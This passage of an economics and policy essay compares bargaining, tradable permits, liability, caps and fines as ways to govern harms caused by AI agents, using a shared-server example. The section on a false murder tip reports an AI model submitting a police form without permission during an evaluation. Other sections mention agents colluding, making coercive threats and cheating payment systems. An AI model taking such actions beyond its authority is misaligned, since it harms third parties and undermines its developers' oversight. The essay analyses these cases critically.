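| A may run freely | 3 | B pays A 2 to 5 | 12 to 15 | −9 to −6 | 6 |
| B may block | 0 | A pays B 4 to 10 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 6 | 6 |

This result depends on clear rights and costless bargaining, and later economists named it the "Coase theorem". Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption" and dropped it halfway through the paper. *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost*, a guide to the paper, stresses that Coase wanted economists to patiently compare real arrangements, including all their costs.

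Suppose any deal on the server costs $4 to arrange. If A may run freely, a deal would gain only $3, so the agents don't make one. A runs three batches, and social welfare is $3. If B may block A, a deal would gain $6, so the agents make one and A runs two batches, but the $4 cost leaves social welfare at $2. Social welfare is therefore higher when A holds the right, even though the agents reach a deal only when B holds it. Giving A the right to run exactly two batches would be better still, because social welfare would be $6 without a deal. But the planner would need to know the best outcome in advance, just as it does to set a flat charge.

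Coase considered other ways to avoid the cost of making a deal. One firm could own both activities and choose the best combination of the two. The government could regulate, which Coase thought most likely to help when the harm affects many people, as smoke does. It could also do nothing if every remedy would cost more than the harm.

### What agents might make cheaper

Three recent works argue that AI agents could greatly reduce transaction costs.

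Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, makes the boldest claims in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay written in a personal capacity. In one example, residents' agents quote a price for letting a diesel delivery truck use their street, and the truck's agent either pays or takes another route. A neighbour in labour who needs the fastest route to hospital pays nothing. Krier thinks negotiations that cost $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies, and that 10,000 residents could form a coalition against a polluting factory almost instantly.

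Krier accepts that some of these contracts might cost more to enforce than they are worth, and suggests automated escrow and reputation systems as a remedy. Courts would still have to deal with a trucking firm that refused to pay. Krier also excludes catastrophic harms. Nobody can bargain with a person who intends to release a pathogen, so the state has to forbid such acts.

The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues are more cautious in *The Coasean Singularity*. They expect agents to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. People tend to settle quickly because their time is scarce, whereas an agent can run many negotiations at once for months. But firms may respond by hiding their prices more cleverly, and agents may flood employers with job applications. The effort of applying used to show that an applicant was serious. In a comment on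 the website of the Cosmos Institute, which published Krier's essay, a reader raises the same objection to low-cost bargaining in general. If offers cost nothing to make, B's agent could receive thousands and learn little from any of them. Shahidi and colleagues treat the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

*Scaling Trust* (2026), the thesis behind a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), focuses mainly on enforcement. It observes that nobody will draft a contract over two pence worth of pollution. It proposes that agents use cryptography and secure hardware to prove that they have kept a promise, such as deleting a borrower's financial records after a loan decision. Strangers' agents could then deal with each other without an intermediary platform. ARIA concedes that the cryptography is still impractical for many uses, that early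 agents may leak private information, and that agents skilled in cryptography might collude against people.

These works are arguments about what agents could do, and none reports a working market in which agents bargain over harm. ARIA's thesis also takes its pollution example from Krier, so the two aren't independent support for bargaining. ARIA does plan a test, and the webpage for its nearly £50 million *Scaling Trust* programme describes an arena where agents will run organisations in a small economy, make payments and sell real products.

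### Trading permits under a cap

Tradable permits combine bargaining with a limit on the total amount of a harmful activity. The planner sets the limit, issues permits for that amount and lets the agents trade them.

Suppose a third agent, C, also wants to use the server, and its batches are worth $5, $3 and $1 to its firm. B's losses are the same as before, whoever runs the batches. The best outcome is two batches, one from A worth $6 and one from C worth $5. If the planner gives both permits to A, C will buy one for between $4 and $5, because A's second batch is worth only $4. If it gives both to C, A will buy one for between $3 and $6. Either way, A and C each run one batch, so the planner doesn't have to know which agent needs the server more.

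The permit issuer still has to choose the cap. If it issues three permits, one too many, A uses the third for a batch that is worth $4 to A but costs B $5. B can correct the mistake by buying that permit for between $4 and $5 and leaving it unused. But if the extra batch instead harmed a hundred firms by five cents each, each firm would prefer that another buy the permit.

Even if the permit price collapses, as it did with the colluding refineries, a cap still limits the harm, but a fixed cap can't adjust when circumstances change. In *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, Andrei and Garlappi (2025) argue that both taxes and permit schemes require precise knowledge in advance. They mention a partial remedy in the European Union's carbon market, where a reserve adjusts the future supply of permits according to the current surplus.

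Permits also have to cover similar harms. If A buys a permit from an agent on an idle server and uses it on a crowded one, the number of batches stays the same but the harm rises.

### When neither side knows what the other would accept

So far we have assumed that A and B know each other's gains and losses. In practice, each has a reason to hide them. If A has the right to run freely, it will claim that its third batch is worth more than $2, and B will claim to lose less than $5.

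Suppose each side knows only its own figure and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $6. A submits a sealed asking price and B submits a sealed bid. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the midpoint. The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out an equilibrium for this rule. A asks for two-thirds of its true value of $2 plus $1.50, which is $2.83. B bids two-thirds of its true loss of $5 plus $0.50, which is $3.83. They trade at $3.33. But if B's loss were $3, it would bid only $2.50, and they would miss a deal worth $1. Every deal worth less than $1.50 fails this way, which wastes about 16% of the possible gains.

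Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no cleverer rule can eliminate such losses. Their theorem covers two parties who might trade, each with a private value drawn independently from a continuous range. The ranges overlap, so neither party can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. No scheme can then do all of the following at once:

- make honesty each party's best strategy when the other is honest
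- leave neither party expecting to do worse than by refusing to take part
- run without an outside subsidy
- complete every deal worth making.

The reason is the shortfall that pivot payments caused in the earlier buyer-and-seller example. To keep both sides honest here, the planner would pay A $5 and charge B only $2, leaving it $3 short, which is the whole gain from the deal. Other efficient schemes that keep both sides honest can change the individual payments. But if both values can lie anywhere between $0 and $6, the average shortfall is at least the average gain of $1 per attempt, unless some parties would rather refuse to take part.

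Making negotiation easier doesn't remove this obstacle, because the parties would hold out for a better price even if negotiating took no time or effort. Cryptography can keep the figure an agent submits secret, but it can't ensure that the figure is accurate.

Supporters of bargaining can reply that the same theorem applies to a planner whenever taking part is voluntary. A planner can get around it by compelling everyone to take part, so the advantage of a charge here comes from compulsion. How the rights are first divided also matters. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that partners with roughly equal shares in an asset can always pass it to whoever values it most, without a subsidy. An agent that might end up as either buyer or seller has less reason to misstate its value in one direction. This favours splitting permits fairly evenly over giving them all to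 one side.

Andrei and Garlappi propose "Coasean transfers", which don't require anyone to report anything. Each agent pays the difference between its action and the average, multiplied by a price that varies with an outcome everyone can observe. If the average agent runs two batches and the price is $3, an agent that runs three pays $3 and an agent that runs one receives $3. Payments always sum to zero. They prove that the result is the best that agents can achieve without pooling their information.

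The proof assumes so many agents that no single one affects the average. With only two agents, an extra batch from either one raises the average by half a batch, so that agent faces only half the price. The transfers resemble a market, but a regulator sets the price schedule and everyone has to take part, so they are closer to a charge than to a private deal.

### Deals that need many signatures

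If ten firms took B's place and shared its losses equally, A's third batch would cost each of them 50 cents. If A may run freely, it would drop that batch for a little over 20 cents from each firm. But the firms face a free-rider problem, because each would rather let the other nine pay.

If the firms have the right to block A instead, each can hold out for a larger payment. Two batches are worth $10 to A and cost each of the ten firms 40 cents. Once nine have settled for 40 cents, the tenth can demand up to $6.40. If all ten hold out for even $1.10 each, the total is $11, which is more than the batches are worth to A, and the deal collapses.

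Software can write a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs, which stops free riding. But such a contract also gives every party a veto, so any of them can hold out for better terms. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that when each party has private information and can refuse, the chance of agreement can fall towards zero as the group grows, even if the project is almost certainly worthwhile.

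Krier proposes a bargaining club. When a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that exaggerating gains an owner nothing because everyone receives the same price. This is true of most owners, but not of the one whose figure sets the price. If 99 owners would accept $1,000 and one wants $5,000, the lowest common price that satisfies everyone is $5,000. That one owner could raise it to $6,000 by entering $6,000 instead.

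For persistent hold-outs, Krier adds an annual fee equal to a percentage of the price the owner claims. At 1%, an owner who would accept $1 million but claims $10 million pays $100,000 a year instead of $10,000. This would discourage exaggeration, but Krier's strongest remedy for hold-outs then depends on someone with the power to impose the fee on unwilling owners, the kind of authority that bargaining was supposed to make unnecessary.

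### Payments that make things worse

Bargaining should work when there are only two agents, with full information and free contracts. It can work in the version of the server example where A and B both run batches. Each agent earns $6 if both stop at two batches, but each is tempted to run a third. If each promises to pay the other $2.50 for stopping at two, neither gains from running a third, whatever the other does.

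Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, studied what happens when players can make any binding promise of this kind before they act. They found that the outcome isn't always efficient, even with complete information and costless contracts, because players can also use promises to gain at one another's expense.

*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example based on the game of Chicken. Each player either gives way or goes ahead, and the table lists the first player's payoff before the second's.

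| | Second gives way | Second goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| First gives way | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| First goes ahead | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The highest total payoff is 3, when the first player gives way. Suppose the first player promises to pay the second 20 in that outcome. The payoffs there become −19 and 22, so the first player now does better by going ahead whatever the second does, and the second has to give way. The first player gets 2 instead of 1 and never pays the 20, but the total falls from 3 to 2.

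*Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (2013) summarises Jackson and Wilkie's general result for two players. An equilibrium of the original game survives only if it gives each player at least their "solo payoff", the most they could secure if they alone made promises. In the example, the first player's solo payoff is 2, so the outcome that gives them only 1 doesn't survive.

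In Geffner and colleagues' remedy, players pledge payments over many rounds, with a low cap on each round, and pledging continues only while everyone agrees. In one example, two players each get 0 if both stay put. If both switch, the first gains 10 and the second loses 3, and if only one switches, both lose 2. The first player pledges 1 in each of six rounds, so switching together would leave them with 4 and 3. If the first player stops pledging early, the second ends the talks and both stay put. The cap keeps this threat credible because no single pledge is large enough to make staying put a bad choice.

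They prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, this procedure can reach any outcome that has the highest total payoff and leaves everyone better off than the original equilibrium. Software could easily handle six rounds of pledges, which people would find tedious. However, the proof doesn't show that agents will find these outcomes, and someone has to stop the agents from making larger promises elsewhere.

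### Threats

*Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (2012) notes that Ellingsen and Paltseva extended Jackson and Wilkie's work to let players propose punishments as well as rewards. Coase had already recognised a similar tactic, in which a cattle-raiser might enlarge the herd just to make the farmer pay more to shrink it again. He dismissed such manoeuvres as preliminaries that would not change the final outcome.

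Threats from agents may be harder to dismiss, because extra queries are much cheaper than extra cattle. Suppose A threatens to run a fourth batch that is worth nothing to it but would cost B $7. B would now pay up to $12 to get A down to two batches, compared with $5 before. A person making this threat might be bluffing. But ARIA's list of agents' special abilities includes binding themselves to a future action and inspecting each other's code. A could use these abilities, which also make an agent's promises believable, to prove to B that it will run the fourth batch unless B pays.

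Two things limit the damage. First, B would never pay more than the cost of moving to another server, just as Coase's farmer would never pay more than the $9 it costs to build a fence. Second, the planner can define the right narrowly. If A has a right to only three batches, a fourth has no bargaining value.

### Who starts with the rights, and who bargains well

If B pays A to drop the third batch, the price could be anywhere from $2 to $5, and the better negotiator will get more of the $3 gain. Shahidi and colleagues note that software is cheap to copy, so good negotiators needn't be scarce. But if agents negotiate better with more computing power, good ones may cost more as the stakes rise, at least until extra computing stops helping. They also warn that a platform's agents may steer users towards the platform's interests. Krier would have governments or charities provide basic agents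 to poorer people, much as public defenders represent those who can't pay for a lawyer. A reader on the Cosmos Institute's site sees a worse danger, that a more capable agent could cheat the payment system itself. Such cheating can leave social welfare lower than before the deal, whereas unequal bargaining only changes who gets the gains.

The initial rights matter even more. On the server, A ends with at least $12 if it may run freely and at most $6 if B may block it. Moving the right from A to B costs A at least $6, which is as much as A and B together gain from the better of the two bargains. The firms therefore have good reason to spend money on lawyers and lobbyists before any bargaining starts.

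Krier calls the choice of initial rights constitutional and leaves it to existing law and democratic politics. Krier also concedes that this choice can change the outcome of bargaining as well as the payments. People often demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it, and a poor farmer may sell pollution rights cheaply because they need cash.

Existing law may give little guidance on new kinds of conflict. Coase describes an English dispute over foul air from a well that helped a brewer make beer. The court presumed that the brewer's long use of the well had a legal origin, which Coase thought about as relevant to the economic problem as the colour of the judge's eyes. Agents rarely have even a long history of use to appeal to. Shahidi and colleagues describe the current dispute over agents' access to websites. Site owners object that outside agents profit from data without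 helping to pay for it, while the agents' developers suspect the owners of protecting a monopoly. Until someone decides who holds the right, neither side knows which of them should pay.

### Harm that the bargainers don't bear

Some supporters of bargaining imagine giving every worker an agent to negotiate with employers over automation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that these negotiations would miss much of the harm because it falls on other firms.

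In their model, N identical firms each choose what share of their jobs to automate. Automating a job saves the firm s, but further jobs get harder to automate at a rate k. Laid-off workers spend less, so each automated job also costs the industry ℓ in sales. The firms share that loss equally, so the firm that automates bears only ℓ/N. It therefore automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its jobs, but the firms' joint profit is highest when each automates a share (s − ℓ)/k.

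In the paper's illustrative example, s = 0.70 and ℓ = 0.35, in units of one worker's wage. With seven firms and k = 1, each firm automates 65% of its jobs, although 35% would be best for them jointly. A tax of 30% of a wage on each automated job would lower that share to 35%.

If workers' agents negotiate severance pay, firms automate less, and the workers spend some of the money. But the workers bargain over their own lost wages, not over the sales that rival firms lose. Workers who keep their jobs at those rivals have no claim either. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that severance narrows the gap between how much firms automate and how much would then be best for them jointly, but closes the gap only if severance replaces all the lost income.

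This conclusion depends on how the gap is measured. Under the model's formula, severance of about 0.32 of a wage would also reduce automation to 35%, because a payment for each automated job works like a tax. But workers have no reason to settle on that figure.

The firms could bargain with one another instead. The paper proves that any agreement which leaves out even one firm leads to too much automation, and argues that a complete agreement won't last, partly because rivals can't observe how much a firm automates. ARIA's verifiable commitments might let them observe this, but wouldn't stop free riding. With the figures above, a firm gains about 0.06 of a wage per job from automation if all seven cooperate, but 0.09 if it stays out while the other six cooperate. An agreement that takes effect only when all seven sign would remove the incentive to stay out, though competition authorities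 might well treat it as a cartel.

The size of this harm is also open to dispute, because part of it is a pecuniary effect. The model adds up wages and profits but doesn't count what buyers gain from lower prices.

Regardless of those figures, a deal can harm people who take no part in it. Suppose B pays A $1 to run its third batch on a public website instead of the shared server. A and B both gain, so they can agree to this even if the website's users lose $10, because nobody represents the users.

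## The case for liability or limits instead

Some critics of setting a price on harm in advance prefer liability, which doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing the harm or negotiating over it. The website's users had no part in the deal between A and B, but they could still sue after losing $10. A court could then look at what happened and order whoever caused the loss to pay. Other critics want to prevent the harm through caps, bans or agents trained to respect other people's interests.

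### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, A's firm pays for the harm its agent causes, however careful the firm was. A therefore stops at two batches, as it would under the planner's schedule of rising charges. But damages go to B, and the court can calculate them after seeing the delay.

Under negligence, A pays only if it took too little care. American courts often use a test from Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1947 that a party should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If the court decides that a careful firm would run only two batches, A stops there, owes nothing and keeps $10, while B bears the $4. To decide that, the court has to know what the batches are worth to A as well as what they cost B.

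Courts usually consider how carefully someone acted, not how often. The legal economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that this matters because, under negligence, a careful firm doesn't pay for the harm it still causes and so has no reason to act less often. Suppose A has fitted the rate limiter that a careful firm would use, and B still suffers some losses. A owes nothing under negligence and runs all three batches, whereas under strict liability it pays for B's losses and stops at two. Agents strengthen the case for strict liability because they can repeat an action thousands of times at almost no cost.

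The choice also determines what a victim has to prove. Weil (2024) argued in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* that the creators of the most advanced models should be strictly liable for the harm those models cause. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. An alternative bill from the same group would treat the developer as a manufacturer and have courts decide whether the model was defective, considering its human controls, security and testing before release. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's legal exposure. Such documentation would help most where the court has to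 judge the developer's conduct.

### Rights that a court can price

Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed set out the relation between liability and bargaining in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). A property rule requires anyone who wants a right to pay a price its holder accepts. A liability rule lets somebody override the right without consent if they pay a sum that a court sets. The law can use either rule to protect either party.

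| Rule | Payment | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| B may block A unless A buys consent | A pays B 4 to 10 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 6 |
| A may run but owes B damages | A pays B 4 | 6 | 0 |
| A may run unless B buys it out | B pays A 2 to 5 | 12 to 15 | −9 to −6 |
| B may cut A back but owes A compensation | B pays A 2 | 12 | −6 |

A runs two batches in every row. The last rule looks odd, but an Arizona court applied it in 1972, when it let a housing developer force out a cattle feedlot and made the developer pay for the move.

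A liability rule prevents hold-outs. The tenth firm that demanded $6.40 for its consent to A's queries would receive its actual loss of 40 cents, whether it consented or not. But the court may misjudge the loss. If it values B's losses at a third of their true size, the third batch costs A about $1.67 in damages, and A runs it. B can't refuse the low price as it could under a property rule.

Calabresi and Melamed also describe inalienable rights, which the law forbids anyone to sell. Supporters of bans would make some protections against agents inalienable.

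### When most harm goes untraced

A pays damages only if somebody connects the slowdown to A. Suppose B can do this one time in four. Three batches then cost A an average of $9 ÷ 4 = $2.25 in damages and leave it with $9.75. Two batches leave it with $9, so A runs three.

The standard remedy divides the damages by the chance of tracing the harm. If that chance is one in four, the court orders A to pay four times B's loss, so A again expects to pay $4 for two batches and $9 for three. In this example any multiplier above 1.6 would stop the third batch, but only a multiplier of four makes A's expected bill equal to B's loss.

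Multiplied damages also give firms more reason to hide what their agents did. A firm that reports a $9 harm would owe $36, but would probably owe nothing if it stayed silent. Courts could apply the multiplier only to firms that don't report themselves, since a self-reported harm is certain to be traced.

Incident reporting is already patchy. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public software repository. OpenAI also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the law covers may be part of the reason. If regulators don't hear about incidents this large, B is unlikely to find out what caused an ordinary afternoon slowdown.

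### When the agent cannot pay

Now suppose A's firm can pay at most $6. In the table, courts multiply damages by four, and B still traces one case in four.

| Batches | A's gain | Damages if traced | A keeps on average, if it can pay in full | A keeps on average, if it can pay at most 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 16 | 6 | 8.50 |
| 3 | 12 | 36 | 3 | 10.50 |

A has only $6 to lose, so if B traces the harm, A pays $6 for either two batches or three. The third batch therefore adds nothing to A's expected payment, and raising the multiplier would not change that. Multiplied damages would stop the third batch only if A had more than $24 in assets.

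Economists call such a party judgment-proof, and software agents fit the description unusually well because an agent owns only what somebody puts in its account. Hadfield and Koh discuss giving agents legal personhood, as the law does for companies, with assets in their own names that a court could seize. A's firm could then put $6 in the agent's account and keep everything else out of B's reach.

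Their other suggestion is to register each agent to a person or company that is responsible for whatever it does. B could then recover from the principal's assets, but this goes beyond existing law, which normally makes a principal liable only for what an agent does within its actual or apparent authority. It's hard to say what authority an agent has when it was told to make $1 million on a retail website.

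The developer usually has more money than the user, but it may control a different part of the problem. A's firm decides how many batches to run, while the developer decides what the agent does when it reaches a login page it shouldn't go past. The Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill makes the developer liable for catastrophic harm, exempts businesses and individuals who use the model, and voids contracts that would shift the cost back to them. Its product-liability bill lets courts hold developers, distributors and users jointly and severally liable, so a victim can collect the full amount from any of them that can pay. B could then recover its losses even if A's firm has only $6, but A would still have no reason to stop unless the developer charged more to customers who run harmful batches.

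### Bonds, insurance and identifiers

The server's owner could make A post a bond, which is money that A loses if B traces harm to A. The bond would have to exceed $24 to stop the third batch, and A would have to put up that money to earn $10. This is a nuisance for a large company, but it could deter a start-up with good agents and little cash from entering the market.

With insurance, an insurer pays the damages. If the insurer can see how many batches A runs, a fair premium is $4 for two batches and $9 for three, and A stops at two. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium for both, and A runs three. The law would also have to make insurance compulsory, because A expects to keep $10.50 without full cover and only $6 with it, so it won't buy full cover voluntarily. A premium that depends on the number of batches is still a price set in advance, but it is set by an insurer instead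 of a planner, and the insurer loses money if the price is too low.

Identifiers would make agents easier to trace. If every agent carried a credential linking it to a registered owner, and B could read it in the server's logs, courts would no longer need a multiplier. A would then owe $4 for two batches and $9 for three, and assets of just over $6 would be enough to deter the third. Identifiers would therefore reduce the bond as well. Hadfield and Koh add that records of past conduct would let future trading partners avoid an agent that behaved badly, but an agent may be able to erase or falsify its record. They also ask whether one accidental breach should exclude an agent permanently.

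### Disasters that nobody could pay for

No bond covers a disaster that would bankrupt the developer and its insurers. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that courts address this by adding punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to something worse.

Suppose a type of failure usually does $1 million of harm, but one in 10,000 does $100 billion. No developer can pay $100 billion, so a developer that thinks only about its own losses will mostly ignore that possibility. Spread over 10,000 failures, the $100 billion comes to $10 million per failure. A court would add that $10 million to the $1 million in damages in each ordinary case. The developer would then pay for the disaster before it happened, while it still had money and a reason to fix the problem.

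This is an ingenious way around insolvency, but someone has to estimate the one-in-10,000 chance of an event that may never have occurred. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. Weil accepts that the proposal would require changes in the law. It also works only if smaller failures of the same kind come before a disaster, because the damages have to be collected in those earlier cases.

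### A false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reported that the form indicated the sender might have information about one of the murders. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*). The tip had ended up as spam, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

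This should be an easy case for liability. Anthropic was both the developer and the principal, so there is no argument about which of the two should pay, and it can afford any plausible award.

Under strict liability, Anthropic would owe the cost of the harm. Since the tip went to spam, the harm may be a few minutes of somebody's time. If a detective had spent two days on it, Anthropic might have owed $1,000, or $4,000 if courts assumed that only a quarter of such tips come to light. Neither sum would change how Anthropic tests its models. Even then, the city's claim might fail, because American courts often refuse to let cities recover the cost of ordinary public services from whoever made them necessary. The victim's family could sue for distress, but negligence law rarely compensates distress without physical injury or danger.

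A negligence claim would depend on the precautions Anthropic took. In a separate incident that Anderson reports, Anthropic's model submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped first. An instruction to stop was evidently not a reliable safeguard, and software that blocked every submission would have cost little. Anthropic probably took too little care by Hand's test, but the damages would still be tiny.

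The Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill wouldn't apply, because nothing catastrophic happened. Weil's punitive damages might apply if a court saw the tip as a small instance of a dangerous tendency to act on the outside world without permission. The court would then have to estimate how much a mistaken web form raises the probability of a disaster, and two experts' honest estimates could easily differ by a factor of a thousand.

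The police did not know for 81 days that they had anybody to sue, and this delay weakened the case for liability more than the size of the claim did. The Future of Life Institute's bill would give victims six years from the discovery of an injury, which protects them if an investigation is slow, but not if they never learn of the injury. A duty to report within days would have helped the police more than a right to damages. Anthropic itself responded with a limit, suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as it announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

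### Liability in Congress and Europe

Such incidents have made liability popular with politicians who otherwise disagree. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) describes the Trump administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety and expects conflict over who would pay. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models. The European Union has moved more slowly and withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament who wants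 a new attempt.

The SAFE AI Act is the proposal that most closely fits the case of the police tip. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline on 19 November 2026. The announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), emphasised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. A notice carried by Targeted News Service dates the draft text to 2 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which describes the false tip almost exactly.

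As of 4 December the text was still a discussion draft, not law. Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect, although the government would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models. The draft also goes far beyond liability. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, let the Commerce Secretary block a release, and allow a regulator to limit how fast capabilities grow. Senator Adam Schiff's rival MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so both proposals evidently rest on the view that damages alone are not enough.

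### Prices against quantities

Limits have a respectable economic argument behind them. Martin Weitzman compared them with charges in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). If the planner knows everything, a charge of $3 and a cap of two batches have the same result. Weitzman asked which does less damage when the planner has to guess what the activity is worth.

Let batches vary smoothly. Each further batch is worth b less to A than the one before and does d more harm to B. The planner's estimate of what a batch is worth is off by a random amount with an average of zero and variance σ². The planner sets either the charge or the cap that would be best if the estimate were right. In this notation, Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of the charge is

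Δ = σ²(b − d) / 2b².

The charge does better if b is larger than d, and the cap does better if d is larger than b.

Suppose b is 2 and the planner's estimate is equally likely to be $2 too low or $2 too high, so σ² is 4. If batches turn out to be worth $2 more than expected, A runs one more batch under a fixed charge. If marginal harm is constant, d is 0 and the planner would have wanted the extra batch, which is worth $1 more than the harm it does, so Δ is $1. If the server is near collapse and each further batch does $6 more harm than the last, d is 6. The extra batch is still worth $1 more than the charge, but it does $3 more harm than the charge covers, so Δ is −$2 and the cap is better.

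On the original server, each additional batch is worth $2 less than the last and does $2 more harm, so a charge and a cap work equally well. Errors about B's losses don't affect the comparison unless they are related to errors about A's gains, because A doesn't respond to B's losses under either a fixed charge or a fixed cap. Charges work better under the formula when harm grows steadily, such as a little more delay for everyone, and caps work better when a small overrun brings down a whole system. Overruns are a greater concern when agents all respond to the same price at the same moment.

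### Harm that cannot be undone

A cap can also delay an action until its harm is better understood. Suppose an action is worth $10 to A and is equally likely to do no harm or $18 of permanent harm. The expected harm is $9, so a charge of that amount allows A to go ahead, with an average social gain of $1. But suppose waiting a month would reduce the action's value to $8 and reveal whether it is harmful. A could then act only if the action is safe, which would yield $8 half the time, for an average gain of $4. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and more information is expected, keeping the option open has a value that a simple expected-harm calculation leaves out.

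LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* applies similar reasoning to AI as a whole. It argues that developers should slow down while researchers work out how to keep the most capable models reliably under control, because nobody knows how to do this yet and models have already broken into real companies' systems during tests. In September, a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for binding government safety standards. These arguments are about catastrophes, and they carry much less weight for a slow server, which recovers as soon as A stops.

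Even in the irreversible case, a charge might work if it changed as people learned more. A would know that next month's charge will be either zero or $18, and would voluntarily wait. This fails if a rival's agent can take the $10 first. A then gains $1 on average by acting now and nothing by waiting, so both agents act immediately, though each would have preferred to delay.

### When a fine becomes permission

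Another objection is that a price can change what people think they are allowed to do. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa for *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels for arriving more than ten minutes late. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Lateness at the other four centres hardly changed.

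Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had avoided being late out of consideration or because they were unsure what the centre would do, and that the fine led them to see lateness as a service they could buy for 10 shekels. The study is famous for the size of its effect, but it covered only ten centres, and the fine was trivial next to a monthly fee of about 1,400 shekels. Other evidence is less discouraging. Avner Bar-Ilan and Bruce Sacerdote found in 2004 that drivers ran fewer red lights after Israel more than doubled the fine. Michael Haselhuhn and colleagues found in 2012 that customers who had paid a late fee at a video shop were less likely to return their next film late. The day-care result shows that a small fine can do worse than no fine, but not that fines in general fail.

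If 10 shekels covered the teacher's time, the late-pickup fine didn't fail by Pigou's standard, and the parents who paid it and came late did nothing wrong. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter defined a price as payment for doing something permitted and a sanction as a penalty for doing something forbidden. He argued that officials should use prices when they can measure the harm but don't know how much of an activity is best, and sanctions when they know what people should do but can't measure the harm. A price therefore suits A's batches, while a sanction suits breaking into somebody's computer, because we already know that nobody should do it.

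The day-care effect can occur in the managers who instruct a self-interested agent, but not in the agent itself, because it has no guilt for a fine to displace. The effect might also matter for agents that developers have trained to hold back for reasons other than self-interest.

### Agents built to respect others

The developer of agent A can include B's losses directly in A's objective. If A maximises its own gain minus w times B's loss, it runs two batches for any w between 0.4 and about 1.33. This doesn't require a court to trace the harm or anyone to be solvent. A can also consider harms that no statute lists, as long as it can recognise them.

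However, A's firm earns $10 with such an agent and $12 with a selfish one. Firms will be tempted to choose the selfish agent, and a developer that refuses to sell one may lose customers to a developer that does. Voluntary restraint therefore needs to be backed by a rule. Hadfield and Koh suggest an equivalent of occupational licensing, under which agents working in law, finance or critical infrastructure would need particular training, or could act only on approved platforms.

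The rule could require agents to obey the law, as supporters of "law-following AI" want. But legal duties apply to people and companies, so it isn't clear that a program can break one. A person who knowingly gives the Philadelphia police false information commits a crime, but no one at Anthropic meant to do so. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* proposes that the law place duties on agents themselves without giving them any rights. Developers could then train a model to meet a definite standard, and it would make sense to ask whether the model had violated it.

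That standard allows A to run its third batch, which is legal. Laws cover fraud and trespass far better than congestion. The police tip came from a developer that invests heavily in training its models to behave well, so a regulator could not treat such training as a guarantee of good behavior.

### How the advocates of prices reply

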